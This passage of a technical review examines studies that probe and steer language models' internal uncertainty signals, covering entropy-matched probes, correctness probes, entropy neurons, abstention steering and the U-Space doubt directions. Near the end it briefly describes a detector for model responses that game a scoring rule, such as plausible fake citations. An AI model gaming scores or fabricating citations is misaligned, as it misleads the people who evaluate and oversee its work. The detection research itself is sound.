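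Two other baselines also fell well short on Wikipedia. For the first, the researchers fine-tuned the small model's output layer to imitate the large model and used the entropy of the new output, which scored 0.63 to 0.75. For the second, they trained a probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B on the preceding token's initial embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer processes it. This probe scored 0.54, so the balancing on preceding tokens seems to have worked.

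The gap makes the probes look more accurate than they would be on real text, which contains many in-between cases. When the researchers put these cases back and divided the tokens at a single cut-off, AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to between 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for entropy alone. Most of the loss came from tokens near the cut-off, where the probe was right about half the time. Moving the cut-off between 0.2 and 1 bit made little difference.

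Balancing the classes also hides how rare the epistemic tokens are. On Wikipedia text with the classes in their natural proportions, a small neural network trained to predict LLaMA 65B's entropy found only 14% of the tokens where that entropy was below 1 bit, and about 70% of the tokens it flagged were correctly flagged. A linear version found 2%. AUROC can still be high in such cases because it depends only on how the tokens are ranked. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the information exists than that anyone could use it to flag errors.

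### What the probe might be reading

The labels are based on a larger model's confidence, so uncertainty about a fact that neither model has learned is still labeled aleatoric. In one example from Ahdritz and colleagues, the text breaks off partway through the dates after the name Anastas Ngjela. LLaMA 30B is uncertain how the text continues, so the label is aleatoric, although a reference book could presumably supply the rest of the dates.

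The opposite mistake is possible too. In a blog post about the work, Ahdritz and colleagues mark tokens in a Wikipedia passage on Robert Oppenheimer. LLaMA 7B's top guesses for the first name of Oppenheimer's supervisor are "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while LLaMA 30B is much more confident, so the smaller model clearly lacks knowledge here. But the marked tokens also include words from an examiner's remark, which the larger model seems to have memorised. Whether failing to predict those words reflects missing knowledge or unpredictable language depends, again, on what counts as more knowledge.

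Wrong labels like these should mostly lower a probe's score. They also don't seem to make the probe specific to one large model's gaps in knowledge, since probes trained on last-layer hidden states with LLaMA 30B's labels scored 0.87 on LLaMA 65B's labels.

A more serious possibility is that the probe predicts the labels without detecting any state of doubt. For example, the next words after "supervised by" should be a name, and only one name is right. A model has to represent that a name is coming to predict anything sensible. Because the entropy band guarantees that the small model is unsure, the probe only has to recognise places in a text that have one right continuation. Names, dates and technical terms are common among the epistemic tokens, so a probe that learned to spot them would get many of the labels right.

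This is less damaging than it sounds. Someone who knows that "kichwa" has a single meaning, but is split between two candidates, can infer that their uncertainty comes from ignorance. To tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, a model needs both a representation of "this has one right answer" and the spread of its own probabilities. The experiment doesn't show that the model combines them, because the researchers had already used the spread to select only tokens on which the model was unsure.

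To test whether a probe detects more than the type of word expected next, one could keep the wording identical and let the number of right answers depend on a fact. For example, "Name a daughter of" could come before a parent with one daughter or a parent with three. If the model is equally unsure of its answer in both cases, a probe that only recognises where a name is expected would treat them alike. Ahdritz and colleagues tried a related approach using Wikidata, a database of facts, which would also have removed the need for a larger model. "Stockholm is located in" has one answer, while "Sweden is home to" has many. They couldn't write a diverse enough set of prompts or get the models to respond to them as expected, and left this for future work.

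#### Transfer to other kinds of text

Their main evidence against shallow cues is that the probes still work on text unlike their training data. In the blog post, they say they first suspected that the models' rich representations of language just happened to correlate with the labels. The transfer results made them think that models might encode epistemic uncertainty more directly, though they add, "We're not sure what's going on here!"

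The LLaMA probes transferred to code, scoring about 0.8, which rules out cues specific to encyclopaedia articles, such as how biographies introduce dates. It doesn't rule out the broader cue of having one right continuation, because code has that too, as when only a closing bracket or the name of an existing variable fits. The larger model's advantage on code may also come less from knowing facts than from working out a pattern in the earlier lines.

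A result for Pythia 1.4B suggests that part of the probes' score on Wikipedia comes from simple cues. Probes already worked on the output of the model's first layer, where it has done little processing beyond a first mixing of information between tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the first-layer score as a loose upper limit on the score possible from surface cues.

They also repeated the experiment with copies of Pythia 1.4B saved during training. After 9,000 of its 143,000 training steps, a linear probe on the last layer scored 0.91 on Wikipedia but only 0.57 on code. For the finished model, a probe on the same layer scored 0.86 on Wikipedia and 0.75 on code. Very little training is therefore enough for a high score on Wikipedia, while the information that carries over to code seems to develop later. The comparison is imperfect because a weaker small model is unsure about more obvious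 things, which changes the set of epistemic tokens.

#### Equal entropy, different shape

The entropy band fixes how much the small model's probability is spread but not the shape of the spread. Five tokens at 20% each have an entropy of 2.3 bits, and so does one token at 60% with ten others at 4% each. If missing knowledge tends to produce one shape and open text the other, a probe could tell them apart by shape, which is still a property of first-order uncertainty.

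The results from different layers count somewhat against the idea that the probe uses only the shape of the output distribution. The last hidden state determines the output directly, so a probe that used only the shape should do best there. With LLaMA 7B and 30B, however, the middle layer beat the last one, by 0.94 to 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.82 to 0.76 on code. A better control would be a probe given only the full set of output probabilities. The shape couldn't explain any improvement that the hidden states made on that probe's score.

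### Training on right and wrong answers

Most later studies avoid the need for a larger model by training probes to predict whether the model's answer was right. If a question has one right answer, a wrong answer usually means missing knowledge. But answers also tend to be wrong when the model spreads its probability over many options, and a probe can predict errors from that spread alone.

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) looked for a single direction in the hidden states that predicts errors of every kind. They used nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 16 question sets covering trivia, common sense, school science, maths and code. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of model, layer and question set. With the best layer for each question set, the probes' accuracy was mostly between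 60% and 80%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe directions for different question sets were nearly perpendicular, and a probe trained on one set usually did little better than chance on another. Probes transferred better between similar sets. Those trained on any of three sets of maths problems worked on the other two, and there was a similar overlap among sets that test factual recall. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty.

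The perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so many different probes can fit the same training questions about equally well, and two probes could detect the same signal with very different weights. The failure to transfer is better evidence, but the researchers measured it by accuracy, which depends on the probe's cutoff between "right" and "wrong". A probe could rank the questions in a new dataset well and still score near 50% because its cutoff is wrong for that dataset. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

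Even if the directions are distinct, they divide uncertainty by subject rather than by cause, since doubt about arithmetic and doubt about trivia can both come from missing knowledge. The result still helps in judging the LLaMA probes, because it shows that a probe doesn't automatically transfer to a new domain. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on correctness generalise worse than probes trained on semantic entropy. A probe trained on Wikipedia that reaches an AUROC of about 0.8 on code has therefore probably found something more general than the typical signs of a wrong answer.

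#### What hidden states add to the output

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) compare a score computed from hidden states with the simplest output-based score, the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. They use Bayesian linear regression to predict each layer's update from the hidden state before it. They fit one set of regressions to questions the model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate which set makes the observed update more likely at each layer, then combine the results into one score.

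On about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Bayesian method raised AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.65, using the answer's probability alone, to 0.83. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC stayed at 0.81, and for Ministral-8B and SmolLM3-3B it rose by 0.03 or less. An ordinary probe on the raw hidden states did almost exactly as well as the Bayesian method for all four models.

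Qwen3-8B shows a large gain, but its final score is close to Llama's. The gain seems to reflect how poorly its output probability predicts errors, more than any unusually rich information in its hidden states. As in Ciosek and colleagues' work, the Bayesian distributions describe an observer's uncertainty, not the model's own.

Dakhmouche and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions partly to separate uncertainty about facts from variation in how an answer can be worded. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves only questions with one right answer. The method therefore can't show whether the model's hidden states differ between open questions and questions with a right answer that the model can't give.

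#### Distance from an ideally prompted model

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a definition of epistemic uncertainty instead of a classifier. As in the work of Tomov and colleagues, it is the divergence between the true distribution over next tokens and the model's own. The true distribution is unknown, so they replace it with the output of the same model under the best possible prompt. The two versions share all their weights and differ only in their hidden states, which gives the bound

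KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖.

Here P* and P are the outputs with and without the ideal prompt, h* and h are the corresponding final hidden states, and W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into a score for each token. The scores differ by W(h* − h), and no log-probability can change by more than twice the largest change in a score. So if the hidden states are close, the outputs must be close too.

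The researchers then write the difference between the hidden states as a sum over features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties. For questions about a supplied passage, they propose that three features matter most: relying on the passage instead of memory, understanding the passage, and honesty. They find each direction by running the model on paired prompts, such as "be honest" and "be a liar", and taking the main direction in which the hidden states differ. For understanding, they compare the passage alone with the passage plus the correct answer.

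The derivation is neat, but the final score uses little of it. Nobody knows how active each feature would be under the ideal prompt, so Bakman and colleagues assume that this ideal activity is a fixed multiple of the feature's actual activity. The gap then becomes a weighted sum of three measured activities. They choose the weights to predict whether answers are correct, so in practice the score is a correctness probe with only three inputs.

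The bound guarantees that a small gap means a small divergence, but a large gap may lie in directions that barely affect the output. And if the model's weights lack a fact, prompting helps only if the prompt supplies that fact. This matters less when a passage contains the answer than it would for "kichwa".

The three-feature probe predicts correctness fairly well. With 256 labelled examples for each of three question sets, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for a conventional probe trained on the full hidden state with the same amount of data. The three-feature probe generalized better to unseen question sets, probably because it has so few weights to fit. The researchers didn't match the answers on entropy, so these scores can't show that the features measure epistemic uncertainty in particular.

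### Creating one kind of uncertainty on purpose

Researchers can also create a known kind of uncertainty, rather than sort existing uncertainty, and see whether a probe detects it. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for aleatoric uncertainty. They had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, mainly by leaving out details or using broader terms. A linear probe trained on a total of 480 examples then learned to distinguish the two versions using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

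The probe was nearly perfect for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on three question sets. On the same sets, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was between 0.89 and 0.99. It was at least 0.96 for two medical models, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and BioMistral-7B. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and asking the models how clear the question was gave AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.83.

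Scores this high are a reason to look for a simpler explanation, such as surface differences between the questions. In the pair that Liu and colleagues print, the clear version has about 95 words and gives a pregnant patient's age, temperature, blood pressure and pulse. The vague version has about 37 words, contains no numbers and uses everyday language. A probe could separate pairs like this by length, digits or medical vocabulary. The researchers describe the pairs as differing only in ambiguity, but they report no control for any of these differences.

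Success on a question set that the probe hadn't trained on doesn't rule out that the probe detects wording, because the same rewriting prompt produced the vague questions in all three sets. A better test would use clear questions rewritten in everyday language with every detail kept. If the probe still classified them as clear, wording couldn't explain its success. The test would also need long, technical questions that each leave out one essential fact.

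A second experiment, in which the probe decides when to ask for clarification, also provides limited evidence. The researchers replaced each question that the probe flagged with its clear version, and the models' accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. But the test contained only vague questions, so a probe that flagged every question would have had them all replaced with clear ones. The gain therefore reflects the benefit of clear questions more than the benefit of detecting vague ones.

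The comparison also doesn't separate out missing knowledge, because Liu and colleagues contrast vague questions with clear ones whether or not the model can answer the clear ones. If the probe also gave high scores to clear questions about obscure diseases, it would be detecting difficulty or doubt in general rather than ambiguity. They could check this without a new dataset by running the existing probe on the clear questions and comparing its scores on those the model got right with its scores on those it got wrong.

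#### Making a model forget

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) created epistemic uncertainty instead, because strong models answer most available questions correctly and leave few errors for a probe to learn from. They damaged a model slightly, asked it easy questions, and trained a probe to predict which ones the damaged model got wrong. They then used the probe on the original model.

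The researchers damaged three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, in two ways. Dropout switched off randomly chosen parts of the computation in the attention layers. Unlearning trained the models in reverse on selected questions, so that they became worse at answering them. For the final test, the researchers used hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

They mainly report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a right answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Dropout improved the score over probes trained on the undamaged model in 11 of 12 comparisons, and unlearning did so in 10. For Llama on GPQA Diamond, before the model began its answer, dropout cut the score from 0.719 to 0.267.

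The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. The ordinary probe did so badly because training on easy questions had led it to predict right answers, while Llama got only 25% of the GPQA questions right. Training on a damaged model mostly corrected this overconfidence. It did much less to help the probe identify which answers were wrong. Dropout lowered AUROC in half of the comparisons, and unlearning raised it in only 4 of 12.

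Hager and colleagues also report that probes trained on aleatoric uncertainty did not help recognise epistemic uncertainty. This would be expected if models represent the two differently. The result is ambiguous, though, because correctness probes often fail to transfer even between two sets of factual questions. The probes could have learned to detect features of vague or unanswerable questions, which would not help on well-posed science questions.

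Unlearning could be more useful for this problem than its use so far suggests. It changes what a model knows without changing the question, so the wording can't explain a difference between the hidden states before and after. The researchers didn't take advantage of this. They made the models forget science questions but not the common-sense questions in the same dataset, so a question's topic may help predict its label. A stronger design would compare a forgotten fact with an open question on which the original model is equally unsure. It would also need to control for general damage, for example with questions that the altered model still answers correctly.

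### What each design leaves free

| Study | What the labels separate | First-order uncertainty | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahdritz and colleagues | Tokens a larger model is sure or unsure of | Entropy held within a band of 1 bit | Type of word expected next, shape of the distribution |
| Cohen and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Free to vary | Spread of the answers, type of question |
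| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Free to vary, with the answer's probability as a baseline | Spread of the answers, type of question |
| Bakman and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | Free to vary, with output-based scores as baselines | Spread of the answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Clear and vague questions | Not matched, though output-based scores separate the classes poorly | Length and wording |
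| Hager and colleagues | Right and wrong answers from a damaged model | Free to vary | General loss of confidence, topic |

Only the experiment with paired LLaMA and Pythia models was designed to hold the amount of first-order uncertainty nearly fixed. It gives good evidence that the hidden states of LLaMA 7B carry information about whether a larger model would be certain, beyond the information in the 7B model's output entropy. The medical experiment partly controls for first-order uncertainty by accident, because semantic entropy hardly differs between clear and vague questions. Semantic entropy therefore can't explain the probe's nearly perfect performance, but the wording of the questions easily could.

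In the four studies that use right and wrong answers, how widely the model spreads its probability over different meanings could explain much of the result. This is possible even when a probe beats an output-based baseline, because the probability of one answer, or the variation among five samples, measures that spread only roughly. Kossen and colleagues showed that hidden states encode the spread too, so a probe could predict errors better than the output does just by measuring the same first-order uncertainty more accurately.

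## Does the model use these internal signals?

A model may never use the information that a probe finds. The probe can combine thousands of numbers in whichever way best predicts a label, while the model's later layers respond only to patterns that training made useful for predicting text. For example, a model's hidden states could encode that the name in a question is rare without affecting how confidently the model answers. Steering and patching can test for such an effect.

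### Errors that researchers can detect but not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a decoded error signal could be used to correct the errors. For each of about 10,000 medical exam questions, Liu sampled ten answers with written reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If at least six of the ten were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", because the model could evidently answer the question.

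Linear probes detected these errors moderately well. One separated them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Another separated them from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. Liu then steered the model with directions taken from differences like these, trying 29 configurations that varied the direction, layer and strength. None reliably raised accuracy on a test set of 1,273 questions.

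The steering was strong enough to affect the model's answers. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, it changed between 38% and 56% of them, and with some directions it spoiled at least twice as many as it corrected. The same code also changed how often the model refused requests, so it was working. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The model therefore depends on that direction for something. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation that produces answers, or is itself a part of correct reasoning. A small trained network that altered the hidden states more flexibly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

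These results don't show that the model ignores the error signal. A model could use the signal to hedge or abstain without becoming more accurate, because detecting a probable error doesn't supply the right answer. Timing may also matter. At the end of the prompt, the probe for overthinking did little better than guessing (54.4%), so the signal mostly appears while the model is writing. Zur and colleagues, cited by Liu, found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even when its hidden states still encode uncertainty.

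Whether a model declines to answer is a more direct test. An informal experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SelfAware, a set of questions of which about 30% are unanswerable. A linear probe separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, according to a smaller model that judged its responses, so whether it declined had almost nothing to do with whether a question had an answer. Some of the probe's success may come from wording, since the unanswerable questions include matters of taste and predictions about the future.

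### Neurons that regulate the spread of the output

Researchers understand in some detail part of the mechanism that sets first-order uncertainty. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. Each neuron is a unit of a feed-forward network that, when active, adds a multiple of its fixed vector to the residual stream. An entropy neuron's vector is long but points in a direction that has almost no effect on the token scores.

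A neuron can affect the output indirectly by adding a lot of length to the hidden state in directions that don't affect the token scores. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard size before computing the scores, so the extra length shrinks the components that do affect them, and the scores move closer together. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving both scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The first token is still more likely, but the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits.

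To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues held neurons at their average activation and measured the effect on the model's predictions, first letting the rescaling respond and then keeping it fixed. Fixing the rescaling removed much of the effect for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen ones.

They also gave GPT-2 Small passages that repeated themselves, which made it very confident about the next token. One entropy neuron partly counteracted this confidence. Keeping its activation at the level from before the repetition cut the output's entropy by up to 70%. The neuron acts as a hedge, because it makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the error when the model is confidently wrong. Its activity fell sharply when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition. A second type, token frequency neurons, moves the output towards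 or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Those frequencies are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information.

These models are old and small, but the mechanism matters for experiments that match questions on output entropy, such as those of Ahdritz and colleagues. Two prompts could reach the same entropy in different ways. For one, the token scores might already be close together, while for the other, entropy neurons might have flattened a distribution that clearly favored one token. The hidden states would differ even though the first-order uncertainty was the same.

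An entropy neuron could respond to anything that went with overconfidence in training, such as repeated text. So although the model is in effect discounting its own evidence, this may not be second-order uncertainty. To connect these neurons with second-order uncertainty, researchers would have to show that they respond differently to a fact the model doesn't know and to an open question.

### Shared machinery for recall and uncertainty

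A model's judgement of its own knowledge could come from separate machinery or from the same process that looks up the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *SCIURus*, using eight Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state to predict the proportion that were right.

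They then used causal tracing, a form of patching. For a question like "What is the owner of Google Street View?", they first ran the model normally. In a second run, they replaced the input vectors for "Google Street View" with zeros, so the input no longer identified the subject of the question. In each further run, they kept those vectors at zero but copied in one hidden state from the normal run. If that hidden state carries the information needed to recall the fact, the probability of the right answer should recover.

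If recall and uncertainty share machinery, the probe's output should recover by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_blank) / (m_normal − m_blank) = (p_restored − p_blank) / (p_normal − p_blank).

m is the probability of the right answer's first token, and p is the probe's output. If restoring a hidden state brings m halfway back, it should also bring p halfway back. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m across the places where the researchers restored a hidden state. They also switched off attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. The layers whose removal hurt accuracy most also tended to change the probe's output most, and this relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

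The two measures did not always move together. Restoring the word "Google" in the example raised the probe's output but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google". Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model may suppress words already in the question to avoid copying them by mistake.

They conclude that largely the same parts of the model handle recall and uncertainty. Some of this overlap results from the design, because the probe reads the same final hidden state that the model uses to compute its answer. Damage to anything needed for recall is therefore likely to change both the answer and the probe's output. A probe that merely recognised famous names would also react when the name was blanked out. Because "uncertainty" here means the output of a trained probe, the result doesn't show where the model's own statements about its confidence come from.

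If the conclusion is right, a failed attempt to look something up may produce a signal of missing knowledge as a by-product. That would give a model a plausible way to distinguish "kichwa" from a coin toss, where there is no fact to look up. The experiment can't test this because its questions mostly required factual recall and none were open.

### Directions that carry over to behaviour

Better evidence that a model uses its uncertainty comes from directions found in one task that also affect another. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* uses factual multiple-choice questions to find directions in the residual stream that track the model's uncertainty, measured from its scores for the options. The same directions carry over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence, and to delegation, where the model passes a question on instead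 of answering it. Steering along them changes how the model delegates. Removing them has a weaker and more selective effect, so they can influence delegation, but it probably doesn't depend on them alone.

The model therefore seems to reuse one internal signal for several purposes. But the signal is first-order, because the researchers located it using the spread of the answer scores. A model that delegated based on spread alone would also hand over a question about a fair coin toss, although no helper could predict the toss any better. Adding open questions to the delegation task would show whether the model can detect when help would be useful.

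This ability may depend on later training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* proposes that models already have a weak capacity for self-evaluation, which later training connects to confidence reports and decisions to delegate. It predicts that self-evaluation becomes easier to decode after this training. Results from Cohen and colleagues broadly fit this idea. Their probes for wrong answers worked better on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models than on the base versions, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones.

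#### Steering models to abstain

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, studied abstention in vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of tasks, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. Some of the unanswerable versions hide the outcome behind a wall. Others end before a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, has finished. The rest show the full video but ask a question that can't be answered from it, such as one about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

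The 16 models tested abstained on only 3% to 49% of the unanswerable versions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. Telling models to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient often made them abstain much more, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rising from 30% to 83%.

The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable versions, and tested them on a different kind of unanswerable task. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, though these scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer. Scores changed little when they kept only the unanswerable cases the model answered confidently, so the model encoded the difference even when its answer didn't reflect it.

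To test whether the difference could affect behaviour, they used the gap between the two versions' average hidden states at one layer as a steering direction, adding it while the model answered a different kind of question. The table shows how often models declined to answer answerable questions before and after steering.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
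| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

Subtracting the direction made all three models abstain less on unanswerable questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, adding it barely increased abstention unless the prompt allowed the model to abstain. Pramono and colleagues describe this as a gate on the output, which is closed by default in Qwen3-VL-8B, partly open in Gemma and absent in LLaVA. The same steering may work under one prompt and not another, so a null result under a single prompt is weak evidence that a model can't use a signal.

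Two of the kinds of unanswerable question resemble missing knowledge and chance. In the first, a wall hides the outcome, so evidence exists but is out of view. In the second, the scene is chaotic, as when dice are still tumbling, and the outcome depends on details too fine to see in the video. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the directions for these two cases were nearly perpendicular. Directions from the scenes with walls, and from unanswerable questions about those scenes, raised abstention on other kinds of task from 11% to 75%, while directions from the chaotic scenes and the questions about them raised it only to 15%. All the directions had the same length, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the large effect.

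One direction, derived from unanswerable questions about scenes with nothing hidden, made Qwen3-VL-8B decline every answerable question about the chaotic scenes in the test. This suggests that the model's internal signals for doubt arising from text and from video have something in common.

The nearly perpendicular directions may not be separate representations of missing knowledge and chance. The unanswerable chaotic videos also end early, while their answerable partners show the outcome, so the direction for chaos may mark a video that was cut short. Both directions also lead to the same response, abstention, when they have an effect at all. If the model used them to distinguish a hidden outcome from an unpredictable one, they should lead to different responses, such as asking to see behind the wall when the outcome is hidden and giving odds when it is unpredictable.

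### U-Space: directions built from words of doubt

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify different causes of uncertainty inside a model. It uses recent open-weight reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small) that are larger than most of those in the probe studies. Its directions are built from lists of words rather than by training a probe on labelled answers.

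#### The Jacobian lens

The method depends on translating hidden states into words. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead estimates what those layers do:

J̄_ℓ = average of ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative describes how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer's hidden state at the same token or a later one, t′. Averaging it over many ordinary passages gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix and then applying the final scoring step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The score roughly measures how strongly the hidden state inclines the model to use that word now or later.

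The calculation also works backwards, giving each word a direction at a given layer. Moving the hidden state in that direction raises the word's score. The lens is an approximation because it replaces many nonlinear layers with one average linear map. But it needs no labels, and Braun and colleagues fitted it to Magistral Small with only 100 passages of Wikipedia text.

#### From words to four directions

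The method starts with 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty, both sets taken from published lists. A separate language model sorts the words into four categories by comparing them with short definitions.

| Category | What it covers | Examples of its words |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Content that is unclear or has several meanings | "ambiguous", "unclear" |
| Incompleteness | Missing information or knowledge | "unknown", "unexplained" |
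| Conflicting evidence | Claims or sources that disagree | "contradictory", "inconsistent" |
| General uncertainty | Doubt with no particular cause | "dubious", "doubtful" |

The direction for each category is the average of the directions of its uncertain words minus the average for its certain words. The four results are then adjusted to be exactly perpendicular, so they would be perpendicular whether or not the model represents the four kinds of uncertainty separately.

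To get a single score, Braun and colleagues project the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning onto the four directions. They rescale the four projections so that their squares add up to 1, which removes the overall strength and keeps only the pattern. If a_c is the rescaled projection for category c, the score is

A = √( Σ [ln(1 + e^(2a_c))]² ).

Positive projections raise the score a lot, and negative ones add little. The paper multiplies A by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning. It calls A a "second-order" signal, meaning uncertainty that the model could put into words, but A is a self-evaluation signal rather than second-order uncertainty.

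#### How well the score predicts errors

The researchers tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, trivia, olympiad mathematics and graduate-level subjects. Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, so output length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686. To control for this, the researchers also compared answers only with others of similar length. The results below come from that comparison.

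| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of output | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Doubt directions alone (A) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Doubt directions times entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The combined score did better than either of its parts and all the other methods compared. The margins were small except on Magistral Small, and part of the lead depends on controlling for length. Without that control, a method that needs five extra passes through the model did better than the combined score on Gemma (0.751 against 0.732). Probes trained on right and wrong answers from the same benchmark also did better, but fell behind when applied to other benchmarks.

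The directions don't just detect words of doubt that the model has already written. Counting such words in the reasoning predicted errors much less well, and for Gemma the combined score worked equally well on reasoning that contained none of them. The hidden state also leans only slightly towards doubt. When the researchers decoded the final reasoning state with the Jacobian lens, at least one of these words was among the 100 most likely for only 10% of Gemma's answers and under 2% of the other models'.

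These results are evidence for a general signal of doubt that adds some information beyond entropy, but they are much weaker evidence for four separate signals, because the formula for A hardly distinguishes between them. If all four projections are positive and equal, A is 2.63. If one category is active and the others are zero, A is 2.44, whichever category it is. If all four are negative and equal, A is 0.63. Most of the score's range therefore comes from the contrast between doubt and certainty, and a single direction for doubt might predict errors almost as well.

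#### Whether the four categories are separate

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence for the categories with a test that runs in the opposite direction, from prompts to words. For each category, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ in one detail, and neither contains explicit words of doubt. In one pair, a shipping charge consists of freight, duty and handling. The handling fee is 85 pounds in one version, and in the other nobody recorded it. They averaged the difference in Qwen3.5-27B's hidden states across the pairs and decoded the average with the Jacobian lens.

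The decoded words mostly suit the categories. Ambiguity gave "ambiguous", conflicting evidence gave "controversial", and general uncertainty gave "dubious". Incompleteness gave words for being unable to do something, many in Chinese, though the prompts were in English. Ten random directions gave no interpretable words. This makes it less likely that the researchers imposed their word lists on the model.

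However, the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence overlap heavily. The similarity between them was between 0.51 and 0.65, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 0. This suggests that the three kinds of problem share a common signal, perhaps that something is wrong with the question, and that each adds something of its own. Making the directions perpendicular hides the shared part.

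The categories also don't match the distinction between missing knowledge and open questions. Incompleteness covers missing knowledge in principle, but the example leaves a number out of the prompt, so no model could supply it. A reader who knew nothing about shipping could distinguish the two versions from the text alone. The paper describes no pair that contrasts a fact the model has learned with one it hasn't, as "kichwa" would require, and none of its four categories is for chance.

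U-Space's map of a model's reasoning needs similar caution. It gives every token a share of each category, and the shares always add up to 100%, so some category has the largest share even when there is little uncertainty. For example, in an answer about whether Hamlet loved Ophelia, the word "her" at the end counts mainly as general uncertainty.

Braun and colleagues also applied their method to emotions. Among online comments labelled as negative, the direction for sadness identified the sad ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a direction built from negative words in general. A similar test for uncertainty would use questions labelled as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and measure whether each category's own direction identifies its questions better than a direction for general uncertainty does.

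Another of their extensions shows that a direction's label can be misleading. They built a direction to detect responses that game a scoring rule, starting from words that the lens decoded from examples. It separated these responses from honest ones with an AUROC above 0.9, but they report that it picked up absurdity and pretence rather than an intention to cheat. It was worst at detecting cheats that look ordinary, such as plausible fake citations. A direction for "incompleteness" could likewise track how people write about missing information more than whether the model itself lacks information.

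#### Steering one category at a time

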